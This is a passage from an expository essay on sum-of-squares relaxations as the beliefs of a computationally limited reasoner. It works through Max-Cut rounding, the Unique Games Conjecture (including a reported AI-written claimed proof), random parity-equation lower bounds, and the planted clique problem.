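is a sum of squares. The estimates for the five edge products must therefore add up to at least −5c, which allows at most 4.52 crossings.

At degree 4 she can use the polynomial that exposed the three coins. For any three vertices, a degree-4 pseudo-expectation must give 1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ an estimate of at least 0, and the same holds if we reverse the sign of one variable. Lines from vertex 1 to vertices 3 and 4 divide the ring into three triangles, which give

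- x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ ≥ −1,
- −x₁x₃ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₄ ≥ −1,
- x₁x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₁x₅ ≥ −1.

When we add these, the two extra lines cancel, and the five edge products add up to at least −3. So at most (5 + 3)/2 = 4 edges can cross, and her highest estimate at degree 4 is exactly right.

### From beliefs to a split

In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a way to turn degree-2 beliefs into an actual split:

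1. Compute a degree-2 pseudo-expectation with the highest expected number of crossing edges.
2. Draw random numbers g₁, …, gₙ from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in which each has average 0 and the average of gᵢgⱼ equals Ẽ[xᵢxⱼ].
3. Put vertex i on the +1 side if gᵢ is positive and on the −1 side if it is negative.

The second step is always possible, because Gaussian variables with a given table of average products exist exactly when the table has no negative eigenvalue. In this sense the reasoner's beliefs fit a distribution, but over real numbers instead of sides. For the three coins, the Gaussian numbers add up to 0 in every draw. Taking signs turns the numbers back into sides but loses some of the cut's value.

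To find how much of the expected cut is lost, suppose arrows i and j meet at an angle θ whose cosine is Ẽ[xᵢxⱼ]. One way to draw the Gaussian numbers is to pick a random vector and measure how far each arrow extends along it. The vector's projection onto the plane of the two arrows is equally likely to point in any direction. The two signs differ when the line in that plane perpendicular to the projection passes between the arrows, which has probability θ/π. The reasoner had expected the edge to cross with probability (1 − cos θ)/2.

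| Angle θ | Believed chance of crossing | Actual chance after taking signs | Actual ÷ believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.250 | 0.333 | 1.3333 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.0000 |
| 120° (triangle) | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.8889 |
| 133.6° | 0.845 | 0.742 | 0.8786 |
| 144° (ring of five) | 0.905 | 0.800 | 0.8845 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.0000 |

The ratio is lowest, just over 0.878, at about 133.6 degrees, where the cosine is −0.689. Every edge therefore crosses the cut with at least 0.878 times the probability she gave it. Summed over the edges, this makes the expected cut at least 0.878 times her estimate, and so at least 0.878 times the true maximum. Tossing a coin for each vertex cuts only half of the edges on average.

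In the ring of five, each edge crosses with probability 144/180 = 0.8, so the expected number of crossings is 4. No split has more than 4 crossings, so every draw must give a best split. The reasoner can also tell that her split is a best one, because her estimate proves that no split has more than 4.52 crossings, and the number of crossings is a whole number.

On other graphs the loss is as bad as the table allows. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, construct graphs for which the semidefinite program gives an expected cut of about 84% of the edges, though no cut contains more than about 74%. Adding the triangle inequalities that fixed the problem on the ring of five doesn't prevent this.

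Their paper also improves the guarantee when at most k edges meet at any vertex. Earlier methods took the Goemans–Williamson split and moved vertices one at a time whenever that helped. Buhai and colleagues instead add a small amount to each gᵢ, based on the preferences of the vertex's neighbours, and then take all the signs at once. The benefit is proportional to the size of these nudges, but the harm, which comes from edges where both ends change sides, is proportional to the square of the size, so small nudges help overall. The ratio rises above 0.878 by an amount of order 1/(k log k).

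### Whether any efficient method does better

No one has published an efficient method that beats 0.878 on all graphs. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives 16/17, or about 0.941, as a ratio beyond which approximation is known to be NP-hard. The main evidence for the range between these numbers is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

In a unique game, the player colours the vertices of a graph from a fixed list of colours. Each edge has a rule that matches the colours one to one, so the colour at one end determines the only acceptable colour at the other. Max-Cut is a unique game with two colours, in which every rule requires the two ends to have different colours. If some colouring satisfies every rule, the player can easily find it by trying each colour at one vertex and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes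 very hard once a few rules can fail. His conjecture is that for every small ε, some number of colours makes it NP-hard to tell games where some colouring satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from games where none satisfies more than a fraction ε of them.

Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that, if the conjecture is true, beating 0.878 for Max-Cut is NP-hard. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this to every constraint satisfaction problem, using a suitable semidefinite program and rounding method in place of Goemans and Williamson's. A pseudo-expectation of any fixed degree takes polynomial time to compute. So if the conjecture is true and P differs from NP, raising the degree from 2 to any fixed number can't improve the guarantee that holds for every graph. It can still help on particular graphs, such as the ring of five.

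Specialists long disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. A theorem that Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed in 2018 implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where half the rules can hold from games where almost none can. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) calls this the best evidence for the conjecture to date. But the conjecture requires the problem to be hard when nearly all the rules can hold, and such games might be easier.

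The evidence against the conjecture came from algorithms. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for unique games whose running time grows like 2 raised to a small power of n, far below the 2ⁿ that many NP-hard problems seem to need. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because translating a hard problem into a unique game could produce a much larger game. In 2012 Barak and five colleagues showed that sum-of-squares proofs of a small fixed degree handle the games on which weaker semidefinite methods had failed. In July 2026, *Mathematics of Data Science* described sum of squares as one of the strongest candidates for refuting the conjecture.

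On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, including a claimed proof of the conjecture. The claimed proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he was "pretty sure" it was a proof, but that apparently no human had understood it yet. He quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found the manuscript nearly unreadable and complained that it used earlier work without explaining how it avoided known impossibility results. She also reported that the release includes separate proofs that beating the known ratio for Max-Cut is NP-hard. If those are correct, the limit of 0.878 doesn't depend on the conjecture.

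A successful Lean check would make an error in the reasoning unlikely. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) points out that the larger risk is that someone translated the theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the computer checked a different statement. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) lists the conjecture among the formalised results, but did not run the Lean code and notes that none of the manuscripts had passed peer review. Later in October, Buhai and colleagues still stated their limit for Max-Cut as conditional on the conjecture, with a footnote on what would follow if OpenAI's proof is correct. The conjecture now looks much more likely to be true than it did in the summer of 2026, but it is too early to treat it as settled.

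### Updating uses up degree

Suppose the reasoner learns that vertex i is on the +1 side. Under a genuine distribution, 1 + xᵢ is 2 when xᵢ = 1 and 0 otherwise, so multiplying by it and rescaling keeps only the cases where xᵢ = 1. She can use the same formula with her own estimates, as long as she didn't already give xᵢ = 1 probability 0:

Ẽ[f | xᵢ = 1] = Ẽ[f(1 + xᵢ)] / Ẽ[1 + xᵢ].

The new rule is linear, gives the polynomial 1 the value 1, and makes her certain that xᵢ = 1. To check the squares, suppose her old beliefs had degree d, and take any polynomial p of degree at most d/2 − 1. Since xᵢ² = 1, we have (1 + xᵢ)² = 2(1 + xᵢ), and therefore

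p²(1 + xᵢ) = ½[p(1 + xᵢ)]².

The polynomial in square brackets has degree at most d/2, so the old beliefs give its square an estimate of at least 0, and the new estimate of p² can't be negative. The updated beliefs are therefore a pseudo-expectation of degree d − 2. If p had degree d/2, the polynomial in brackets could have degree d/2 + 1, and the old beliefs need not give its square a nonnegative estimate.

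An exactly coherent reasoner can update as often as she likes, but one with a pseudo-expectation of degree d can count on only d/2 updates. Five coins show that the limit is real. The reasoner believes that they split evenly, and her estimates have degree 4, enough for two updates. She then sees the coins one at a time, and each is heads:

| Heads seen | Sum she expects from the other coins | Estimate for each of them |
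|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1/4 |
| 2 | −2 | −2/3 |
| 3 | −3 | −3/2 |

After the third update she expects each remaining coin to average −3/2, which is impossible for a quantity that is always +1 or −1. She had no warning, because she still gave the third head a probability of 1/6 before that update. With 101 coins and degree 100, the formula works for fifty heads in a row and gives an impossible estimate of −51/50 after the fifty-first.

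### Deciding after a few updates

The reasoner could also use the formula to choose a split one vertex at a time. She would put vertex 1 on a side at random, using her own probabilities, update on the result, and move on to vertex 2. Doing this for all n vertices would take degree 2n, at which her beliefs fit a genuine distribution anyway. She could instead skip the updates and draw every vertex separately from her initial probabilities. In the ring of five, however, she gives each vertex an even chance of either side, and everything useful in her beliefs is in the correlations between vertices. Separate draws ignore those correlations, so they would cut only 2.5 edges on average.

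*Rounding Semidefinite Programming Hierarchies via Global Correlation* (Barak, Raghavendra and Steurer, 2011) shows that, in suitable problems, a few updates remove most of the correlation. The reasoner can then draw the remaining vertices separately with little loss.

The argument tracks her uncertainty about each vertex j, measured by the variance 1 − Ẽ[xⱼ]², which is 1 when she considers both sides equally likely and 0 when she is certain. The covariance Ẽ[xᵢxⱼ] − Ẽ[xᵢ]Ẽ[xⱼ] measures how much she can learn about vertex j from vertex i. On average, learning xᵢ lowers the variance of xⱼ by the squared covariance divided by the variance of xᵢ. Since no variance exceeds 1, the average drop is at least the squared covariance.

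If the squared covariance, averaged over all pairs of vertices, is at least δ, updating on a randomly chosen vertex lowers the average variance by at least δ. The average variance starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so the average squared covariance must fall below δ after at most about 1/δ updates, however many vertices the graph has.

She then draws each remaining vertex independently, using her updated probabilities. Each edge's chance of crossing the cut differs from her estimate by half the covariance of its two ends. The updates don't change the expected value of her estimate, because she draws each result with the probability she gave it.

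The argument bounds the average squared covariance over all pairs, but Max-Cut depends only on pairs joined by an edge. This difference hardly matters in a dense graph. If half of all pairs have an edge, then an average squared covariance of 0.005 over all pairs means an average of at most 0.01 over the edges. The typical covariance on an edge is then at most 0.1, so separate draws lose at most 5% of the edges compared with her estimate. But in a very long ring, neighbours can be strongly correlated while almost all other pairs are nearly independent, so the average over all pairs is small from the start.

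Barak and his co-authors show that the method works on a wider class of graphs, those whose table of edges has only a few large eigenvalues when rescaled so that the largest is 1. On these graphs, strong correlation along the edges forces noticeable correlation between random pairs, which further updates can reduce. The number of updates needed grows with the number of large eigenvalues and with the accuracy required. The method can come arbitrarily close to the best split on such graphs, improving on the 0.878 ratio. This doesn't conflict with the Unique Games Conjecture, because the problem could still be hard on graphs with many large eigenvalues. For unique games, they also bound the number of updates in every case, and their method matches the worst-case running time of the 2010 algorithm.

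The degree needed is very high in practice. In the dense example, reaching an average squared covariance of 0.005 could take 200 updates, which would require a pseudo-expectation of degree about 400. Even degree 6 is impractical to compute for 100 variables. Barak and his co-authors show that the method needs only some of the estimates in the full moment matrix. In some cases this reduces the running time from n^O(r) to 2^O(r) times a fixed power of n, where r is the number of updates.

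## Random parity equations: believing an unsatisfiable system

On Max-Cut, the reasoner's degree-2 estimate exceeds the true maximum by at most about 14%, and on the ring of five she can correct it by using degree 4. She does much worse with random parity equations. She can be certain of every equation in a system where no assignment satisfies much more than half of them, and no fixed degree corrects this.

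A parity equation has the form xᵢxⱼxₖ = +1 or xᵢxⱼxₖ = −1, where each variable is +1 or −1. The product is +1 when an even number of the three variables are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. Computer scientists call the problem of satisfying such equations 3-XOR. To build a random system, we pick three different variables at random for each equation and toss a fair coin for the sign on the right.

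Suppose there are n variables and 10n equations. A given assignment satisfies each equation with probability 1/2, so it satisfies all of them with probability 2^(−10n). There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the chance that any of them is a solution is at most 2ⁿ × 2^(−10n) = 2^(−9n). With 100 variables, this bound is about 10⁻²⁷¹.

A similar count rules out near-solutions. The chance that a given assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1/2 + δ of m random equations is at most e^(−2δ²m), so the chance that any of the 2ⁿ assignments does is at most 2ⁿe^(−2δ²m). For large n, almost certainly no assignment satisfies more than 70% of 10n equations, or more than 55% of 140n equations. Some assignment always satisfies at least half, because reversing every variable changes the sign of each product of three, so every equation holds for either the original assignment or the reversed one.

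### How to believe all the equations

Grigoriev proved that refuting certain parity systems takes a degree proportional to n (*Linear lower bound on degrees of Positivstellensatz calculus proofs for the parity*, 2001). Schoenebeck rediscovered the argument in 2008 and applied it to random systems (*Linear Level Lasserre Lower Bounds for Certain k-CSPs*). Barak explains their construction in *SOS Lecture 3* by comparing two observers, one with unlimited computing power and one without.

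Suppose the unlimited observer knows only that x₇x₁₃x₂₂ = −1 and x₂₂x₄₄x₆₀ = +1, and gives equal probability to every assignment that satisfies both. Multiplying the equations cancels x₂₂, because its square is 1, so he is also certain that x₇x₁₃x₄₄x₆₀ = −1. Every other product of different variables is +1 in half the solutions and −1 in the other half, so its average is 0.

The limited reasoner does the same with all the equations, but keeps only products of at most d variables:

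1. She gives the left side of each equation the sign on its right side.
2. When she knows the signs of two products, she multiplies them and cancels repeated variables. If at most d variables remain, she gives the result the product of the two signs. She repeats this until she finds nothing new.
3. She gives every other product of at most d variables the estimate 0.

These estimates make her certain of every equation. To show that they form a pseudo-expectation of degree d, we need to check that step 2 never gives one product both signs and that no square gets a negative estimate.

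### Why she finds no contradiction

Four equations are enough for a contradiction:

- x₁x₂x₃ = +1
- x₁x₄x₅ = +1
- x₂x₄x₆ = +1
- x₃x₅x₆ = −1

Each variable appears twice, so the four left sides multiply to 1, while the right sides multiply to −1. A reasoner with degree 4 notices the contradiction. She gets x₂x₃x₄x₅ = +1 from the first two equations. Multiplying by the third gives x₃x₅x₆ = +1, which contradicts the fourth.

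Such a group is unlikely to occur in a large random system. With 10n equations, the expected number of groups with this pattern is about 540,000/n², or 0.005 for 10,000 variables, and only half of those have contradictory signs. In general, the expected number of groups of c equations that contain only v variables grows like n^(v − 2c) when c and v are fixed. The variables can all cancel only if each appears at least twice, so v is at most 1.5c. The expected number of such groups is therefore at most of order n^(−c/2), which goes to 0 as n grows.

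Larger contradictory groups exist, because the system has no solution. The proof that she doesn't find them uses a property called expansion. In a large random system, it is almost certain that every group of c equations contains at least 1.7c different variables, as long as c is below some limit K proportional to n. The c equations have 3c places for variables. If u variables survive when we multiply the equations together, each of the others fills at least two places, so 3c ≥ u + 2(1.7c − u). The product therefore has at least 0.4c variables.

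When she multiplies two products, the result relies on at most as many equations as the two rely on in total. The first product to rely on more than K/2 equations therefore relies on at most K, so at least 0.2K variables remain in it. If d is below 0.2K, she never keeps such a product, and everything she deduces relies on at most K/2 equations. If she had deduced both signs for the same product, the equations used in the two deductions would together form a group of at most K equations in which every variable cancels, and expansion rules this out.

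Expansion also implies that, up to a degree proportional to n, she never deduces the value of any single variable. She is certain of all the equations but gives each variable probability 1/2 of being +1.

The constant of proportionality is small. With 10n equations, the simplest version of the counting argument guarantees the ratio 1.7 only for groups of up to about n/10⁹ equations. The theorem therefore describes how the required degree grows but gives little direct information about systems of practical size.

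### Why no square gets a negative estimate

To check the squares, we sort all products of at most d/2 variables into classes, putting two products in the same class if she has deduced the sign of their product. For example, if x₁x₂x₃ = +1, then x₁x₂ and x₃ are in the same class, because she is certain they are equal. If A and B are in the same class, and B and C are in the same class, then so are A and C, because AC is the product of AB and BC and has at most d variables.

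Any two products in a class are certain to be equal or opposite, so we can write each one as +1 or −1 times a chosen member of the class. Let q be a polynomial of degree at most d/2. If all its terms belong to one class, her estimate of q² is the square of the sum of its coefficients, after changing the sign of those whose products are opposite to the chosen member. If q has terms from several classes, she estimates each product of terms from different classes as 0, so her estimate of q² is the sum of the squares for each class, which can't be negative.

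### How large the mistake is

For any d variables, her estimates match an actual probability distribution, which gives equal probability to every assignment that satisfies her deductions about those variables. When two sets of d variables overlap, their distributions agree on the shared variables. A bookmaker who bets with her on only d variables therefore can't guarantee a profit.

The bookmaker can win a great deal by betting on the whole system. The reasoner will pay 1 for a ticket on each of the 10n equations, and the tickets almost certainly pay at most 7n in total, whatever the outcome. With 1,000 variables, she then loses at least 3,000 of the 10,000 she paid. The reasoner who believed that 101 coins split evenly lost only a quarter of one ticket's payout when the bookmaker bet on all 5,050 pairs.

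Schoenebeck applies the same beliefs to satisfiability. A clause such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" has three literals, each a variable or its negation. The requirement that an odd number of them be true is a parity equation, and any assignment that satisfies it also satisfies the clause. A reasoner who believes the parity equation for each clause therefore also gives each clause expectation 1. A large random formula with three literals per clause almost certainly has no solution once it has more than 4.49 clauses per variable, yet she can be certain of every clause.

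Her beliefs also carry over to some graph problems. The graph has four vertices for each parity equation, one for each way of setting its three variables that makes it true, and a link between any two vertices that give some variable different values. The size of the largest set of vertices with no links between them equals the maximum number of equations that can be true together. With m equations, she expects this set to have m vertices, but it really has little more than m/2. She expects the smallest set of vertices that touches every link to have 3m vertices, but it really has close to 3.5m.

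### More equations make the contradiction easier to find

As equations are added, those in small groups share more variables, so contradictions involve fewer equations. With Δn equations, the expected number of groups of c equations that contain at most 1.5c variables is roughly (KΔ√(c/n))ᶜ, where K is now a constant. This number is tiny until c reaches about n/Δ², so we might expect the degree needed for a refutation to fall like n/Δ² too.

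Kothari, Mori and colleagues (2017), in *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP*, proved that no refutation exists below a degree of order n/(Δ² log Δ), for both 3-XOR and 3-SAT (satisfiability with three literals per clause). Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm (2016), in *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold*, had already found refutations at degree about n/Δ², up to logarithmic factors. For a million variables, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

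| Equations | Δ | Degree needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 100 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | a small constant |

At degree 100, the moment matrix for a million variables has about 10²³⁵ rows, so the reasoner can't practically show that even the system with 100 million equations is unsatisfiable. With n variables, she needs about n^1.5 equations to do this at a fixed degree, and hence in polynomial time. Kothari and colleagues combine their bound with a theorem of Lee, Raghavendra and Steurer to show that no other semidefinite program of polynomial size can do better.

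The refutations of Raghavendra and colleagues show that every assignment satisfies at most slightly more than half of the equations. This is called strong refutation, and it is stronger than proving that the system has no solution. Their method arranges the signs of the equations in a large matrix whose largest eigenvalue limits how many equations can hold. At higher degrees they use larger matrices, and because the order of the variables in a product doesn't matter, they can average over different orders to get a tighter limit.

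For other kinds of constraint, the reasoner's estimate can fall in steps. In 1-in-3-SAT, each constraint requires exactly one of its three literals to be true. With n variables and n^1.1 random constraints, no assignment satisfies much more than 3/8 of the constraints. Kothari and colleagues show that the highest estimate nevertheless stays at about 3/4 until the degree reaches roughly n^0.8, then drops to about 3/8. For a million variables, there are about 4 million constraints, and the drop comes at a degree of about 63,000.

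Below the critical degree, the reasoner can believe in any distribution over a constraint's three literals that makes each pair look like independent fair coins. One such distribution gives equal probability to the four assignments in which an odd number of the literals are true. Exactly one literal is true in three of those four assignments, which is where the 3/4 comes from. For a parity equation, a distribution of this kind satisfies the equation every time, so she can be certain of it.

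Later papers extend these results. *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^(k/2) Threshold* (2025) uses a theorem of Hsieh, Kothari and Mohanty for systems where the signs are random but the triples of variables can be chosen in any way. The paper states the theorem directly in terms of beliefs. Once there are enough equations for the degree, every pseudo-expectation gives an expected fraction of satisfied equations close to half. *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (2026) studies constraints without random negations, and *From NP-Hardness to Exact Tractability Through Sample Abundance* (2026) proves the lower bound again for systems where each equation takes one variable from each of three groups.

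With slightly more than n^1.5 equations, the reasoner may not need the squares test. *An Approximate Cauchy-Schwarz Inequality and Improved Bounds for Sherali-Adams Refutation* (2026) shows that the weaker Sherali–Adams method can also refute random systems of this size. It uses linear programming and requires only that the estimates for each small set of variables fit a genuine distribution. With fewer equations, the exact degree is still slightly uncertain because, according to *The Kikuchi Hierarchy is Sharp for kXOR* (2026), a logarithmic factor separates the proven lower bound from the degree of the known refutations.

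### Gaussian elimination

Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for linear equations, solves parity equations quickly, so this example is not good evidence about the limits of efficient reasoning. The method uses one equation to express a variable in terms of the others, substitutes this into the remaining equations, and repeats. If the system has no solution, some equation eventually becomes +1 = −1. With 10n equations in n variables, this takes about 10n³ steps, or 10 billion for 1,000 variables, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

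Elimination succeeds because it can work with long products. After many substitutions, an equation may contain 500 of the 1,000 variables, but a computer can store it as a list of 1,000 bits and needs to keep only 10,000 equations at a time. A reasoner of degree 500 can also handle this product, but she has to hold estimates for all the other products of up to 500 variables. When a proof needs only a few long products, a limit on degree is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on computing time.

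The objection also applies to systems that have a solution. The expansion argument uses only the triples of variables, so the construction works for any choice of signs. Suppose someone picks a hidden assignment and sets all the signs to match it. The 10n equations then determine almost every variable, and elimination finds their values, but the reasoner still gives each variable probability 1/2. The observer in *A different type of pseudo* gave a variable probability 60% because she had no feasible way to find its value, whereas the reasoner here ignores an efficient method.

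So sum-of-squares beliefs are not the beliefs of every efficient reasoner. One could try letting a sum-of-squares reasoner use elimination too. A student asked Barak whether any algorithm combines the two methods naturally, and he knew of none. He did point to a proof system by Grigoriev, Hirsch and Pasechnik that uses the same rules as sum of squares but counts a polynomial's degree only after terms have cancelled.

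### When some equations may be wrong

The usual reply is that elimination works only if every equation is exactly right. Suppose each equation independently has a 1% chance of having the wrong sign. A product of c equations then has the correct sign with probability (1 + 0.98ᶜ)/2. This is about 57% for 100 equations and almost exactly 50% for 500, so the long products that elimination relies on carry almost no information. Elimination finds a contradiction whether 99% of the equations are right or they are completely random, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

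Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, for every small ε, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations from systems where none satisfies more than 1/2 + ε. Barak argues that sum of squares hardly distinguishes satisfying all the equations from satisfying almost all of them. If sum of squares at some fixed degree could separate perfectly satisfiable systems from those where little more than half the equations can hold, it would probably also solve Håstad's problem. On this view, the reasoner fails on perfectly satisfiable systems because her method also has to work on nearly satisfiable ones.

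Håstad's theorem is about the hardest systems, and random ones might be easier. But Raghavendra and colleagues report that when there are fewer than about n^1.5 equations, no efficient algorithm is known for telling random equations from noisy ones with a hidden solution. Sum of squares also stops working in polynomial time below that number.

Elimination is also of limited use to the bookmaker. He can split the 10n equations into five groups of 2n and use elimination to prove that each group contains a false equation, which proves that the reasoner will lose at least five tickets. She will almost certainly lose at least 3n, because in almost every random system of this size, any assignment makes at least 3n equations false. But to prove this for his particular system, he needs a strong refutation, and no one knows how to find one efficiently with so few equations.

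For 3-SAT, elimination doesn't help even when every clause is exactly right, because "or" clauses are not linear equations. Kothari and colleagues note that no known efficient algorithm, not even an unproven heuristic, refutes random formulas with n^1.49 clauses. Feige, Kim and Ofek showed that random formulas with only about n^1.4 clauses have polynomial-size refutations, but their argument doesn't give an efficient way to find them. The reasoner's certainty about an unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula is therefore much easier to defend than her certainty about parity equations.

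### A counterexample with noise in it

For years, the only known examples of a polynomial-time method succeeding where sum of squares provably failed relied on elimination on linear equations. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) found a different type of example in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*.

Zadik and colleagues study a problem with a hidden direction in m-dimensional space. Each data point's coordinate along that direction is a hidden sign, +1 or −1, and its coordinates in all perpendicular directions are Gaussian noise. The task is to find the direction and the signs. Earlier efficient methods needed about m² points. Sum-of-squares lower bounds suggested that the problem was hard with fewer than about m^1.5 points, because a pseudo-expectation can describe such a hidden direction even in purely random data. Zadik and colleagues' method needs only m + 1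 points, so in 100 dimensions it uses 101 points instead of about 10,000.

Any m + 1 points z₁, z₂, … in m dimensions satisfy a linear relation λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + … = 0, and the numbers λᵢ are easy to compute from the data. Along the hidden direction, each point's coordinate is its sign xᵢ, so the signs satisfy the same relation:

λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … = 0.

The unknown direction has dropped out, leaving one equation in whole-number unknowns. Because the λᵢ are random real numbers known to many digits, the equation almost certainly has no solutions in small whole numbers except multiples of the true signs. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, which finds short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points), can find such a multiple in polynomial time.

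This method is as fragile as elimination. The version that Zadik and colleagues analyse keeps more than m⁴ binary digits of each λᵢ, which is over 100 million digits in 100 dimensions. The method fails if even slight noise is added to the hidden signs, and a noisy version of the problem is provably hard under a standard assumption in lattice-based cryptography.

The example still weakens the usual reply to the objection about elimination. The data contain a lot of noise, but none of it affects the coordinate that carries the hidden signs. Zadik and colleagues therefore argue that a problem counts as noisy in the relevant sense only if the noise is independent of the hidden structure and also disturbs it. They regard sum-of-squares lower bounds as good evidence that such problems are hard, but as much weaker evidence when part of the hidden structure remains exact.

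## The planted clique: calibrated estimates of a set that may not exist

The planted clique problem is a fairer test of the reasoner's beliefs than parity equations, because researchers have not found a fast way to solve it despite decades of trying.

A clique is a set of vertices in which every two share an edge. To make a random graph, we toss a fair coin for each pair of vertices and add an edge between them if it lands heads. A given set of k vertices is a clique with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2). In *Planted Clique as a Case Study for Statistical-Computational Gaps*, Merrill and Tsilivis multiply this by the number of such sets and find that the graph contains a clique of 2 log₂ n + 2 vertices with probability at most 1/(2n). The largest clique usually has close to 2 log₂ n vertices, which is about 40 when n is a million.

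Now suppose someone picks k vertices at random and links every pair of them. If k is clearly above 2 log₂ n, this hidden clique is almost certainly the only one of its size, so an exhaustive search would find it. But that search is impractical for k = 42 in a graph with a million vertices, which has about 10²⁰¹ sets of that size.

Faster methods rely on the extra edges that the clique adds. In a random graph on a million vertices, a vertex has about 500,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 500. A vertex in a hidden clique of size k gains about k/2 more. That is one standard deviation when k = 1,000, but only a tenth of one when k = 100. Counting all the edges in the graph has a similar limit. The total has a standard deviation of about 354,000, and a clique of 3,000 adds about 2.25 million edges, while a clique of 100 adds only about 2,500. In 1998 Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and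 Benny Sudakov found a polynomial-time method that works when k is any fixed fraction of √n. No one has published an efficient method for cliques of size n^0.49.

### What to believe about vertex 17

In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, Barak imagines an observer who knows that a graph has a unique largest clique of size n^0.49. He asks what probability she should assign to vertex 17 being in it. The graph determines whether vertex 17 is in the clique, just as a formula with one solution determines x₇, but an observer who can't find the clique needs a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

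Before looking at the graph, she has no reason to prefer one set of k vertices to another, so she starts with k/n. If she then sees that vertex 17 has fewer than k − 1 neighbours, she should drop to 0. If it has slightly more neighbours than average, she should go up a little, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. The number of neighbours roughly follows a bell curve with variance n/4, centred on n/2 for an ordinary vertex and on n/2 + k/2 for a member of the clique. Suppose vertex 17 has n/2 + √n neighbours. Dividing the height of the second curve at that point by the height of the first gives

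e^(2k/√n − k²/(2n)),

which is about 1 + 2k/√n when k is well below √n. Barak writes the factor as 1 + ck/√n for a constant c. With a million vertices and k = 100, the observer starts at 1 in 10,000. If vertex 17 has 501,000 neighbours, she moves to about 1.2 in 10,000.

She could next count the triangles containing vertex 17, and then larger patterns. But suppose someone lied to her and the graph has no hidden clique. She knows no efficient way to find this out, so she would do the same calculations and give vertex 17 a 1.2 in 10,000 chance of belonging to a set that doesn't exist. Barak compares this to working out the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes, and thinks observers with limited computing power can't avoid such beliefs.

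I think her estimate is better founded than the comparison implies. We have no evidence about the eyes of unicorns, but the graph contains evidence about where a clique would be if there were one. If someone had hidden a clique, 1.2 in 10,000 would be the correct probability given only the number of neighbours.

### Estimates that treat all small cliques alike

We can write her beliefs as a degree-d pseudo-expectation over variables xᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if vertex i is in the clique and 0 if not. Her estimates must satisfy xᵢ² = xᵢ for every vertex and xᵢxⱼ = 0 for every pair without an edge, and her estimates of the xᵢ must add up to k.

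Uriel Feige and Robert Krauthgamer proposed a natural choice in 2003, for a weaker method than sum of squares. If a group of a vertices is not a clique, the reasoner gives the product of their variables the estimate 0. If it is a clique, she gives the product

2^(a(a−1)/2) · (k/n)^a.

A group of *a* vertices is a clique in a fraction 2^(−*a*(*a*−1)/2) of random graphs, so her estimate averages (*k*/*n*)^*a* over all random graphs. This is roughly the chance that a hidden clique of size *k* contains the group.

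These estimates work well at degree 2. Let Gᵢⱼ be +1 if vertices i and j share an edge and −1 if they don't, so that the estimate of xᵢxⱼ is (k/n)²(1 + Gᵢⱼ). For a polynomial p = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, multiplying out gives

Ẽ[p²] = (a + (k/n)Σbᵢ)² + (k/n − k²/n²)Σbᵢ² + (k/n)²ΣGᵢⱼbᵢbⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different vertices. Only that sum can be negative. The eigenvalues of a large random table of signs lie between about −2√n and 2√n, so the last term is at least about −2√n(k/n)²Σbᵢ². The middle term outweighs this as long as k is below about √n/2. On a million vertices, the reasoner can therefore believe in a clique of almost 500 vertices, although the largest real one has no more than about 40.

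At degree 4, the same estimates fail at much smaller clique sizes. For a vertex i, let L be the number of clique members linked to i minus the number not linked to i. Take a million vertices and k = 200. If i is in the clique, then L is about 200, and L⁴ is about 1.6 billion. The reasoner gives this case a probability of 1 in 5,000, so it should contribute about 320,000 to her estimate of L⁴. But averaged over random graphs, her estimate is only about 3k² = 120,000, which is what it would be if the clique were unrelated to the edges at i.

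A bookmaker can exploit this with the polynomial k²xᵢ − L². The estimate of its square averages about 3k² − k⁵/n, or roughly −200,000 in this example. The average is negative when k³ exceeds 3n, which for a million vertices means k is at least 145.

The mistake comes from giving the same estimate to every clique of four vertices. If all four share an edge with i, then i might be in the hidden clique with them, which makes the group a slightly better candidate. The estimate for a group should therefore depend on how many outside vertices share an edge with all four members.

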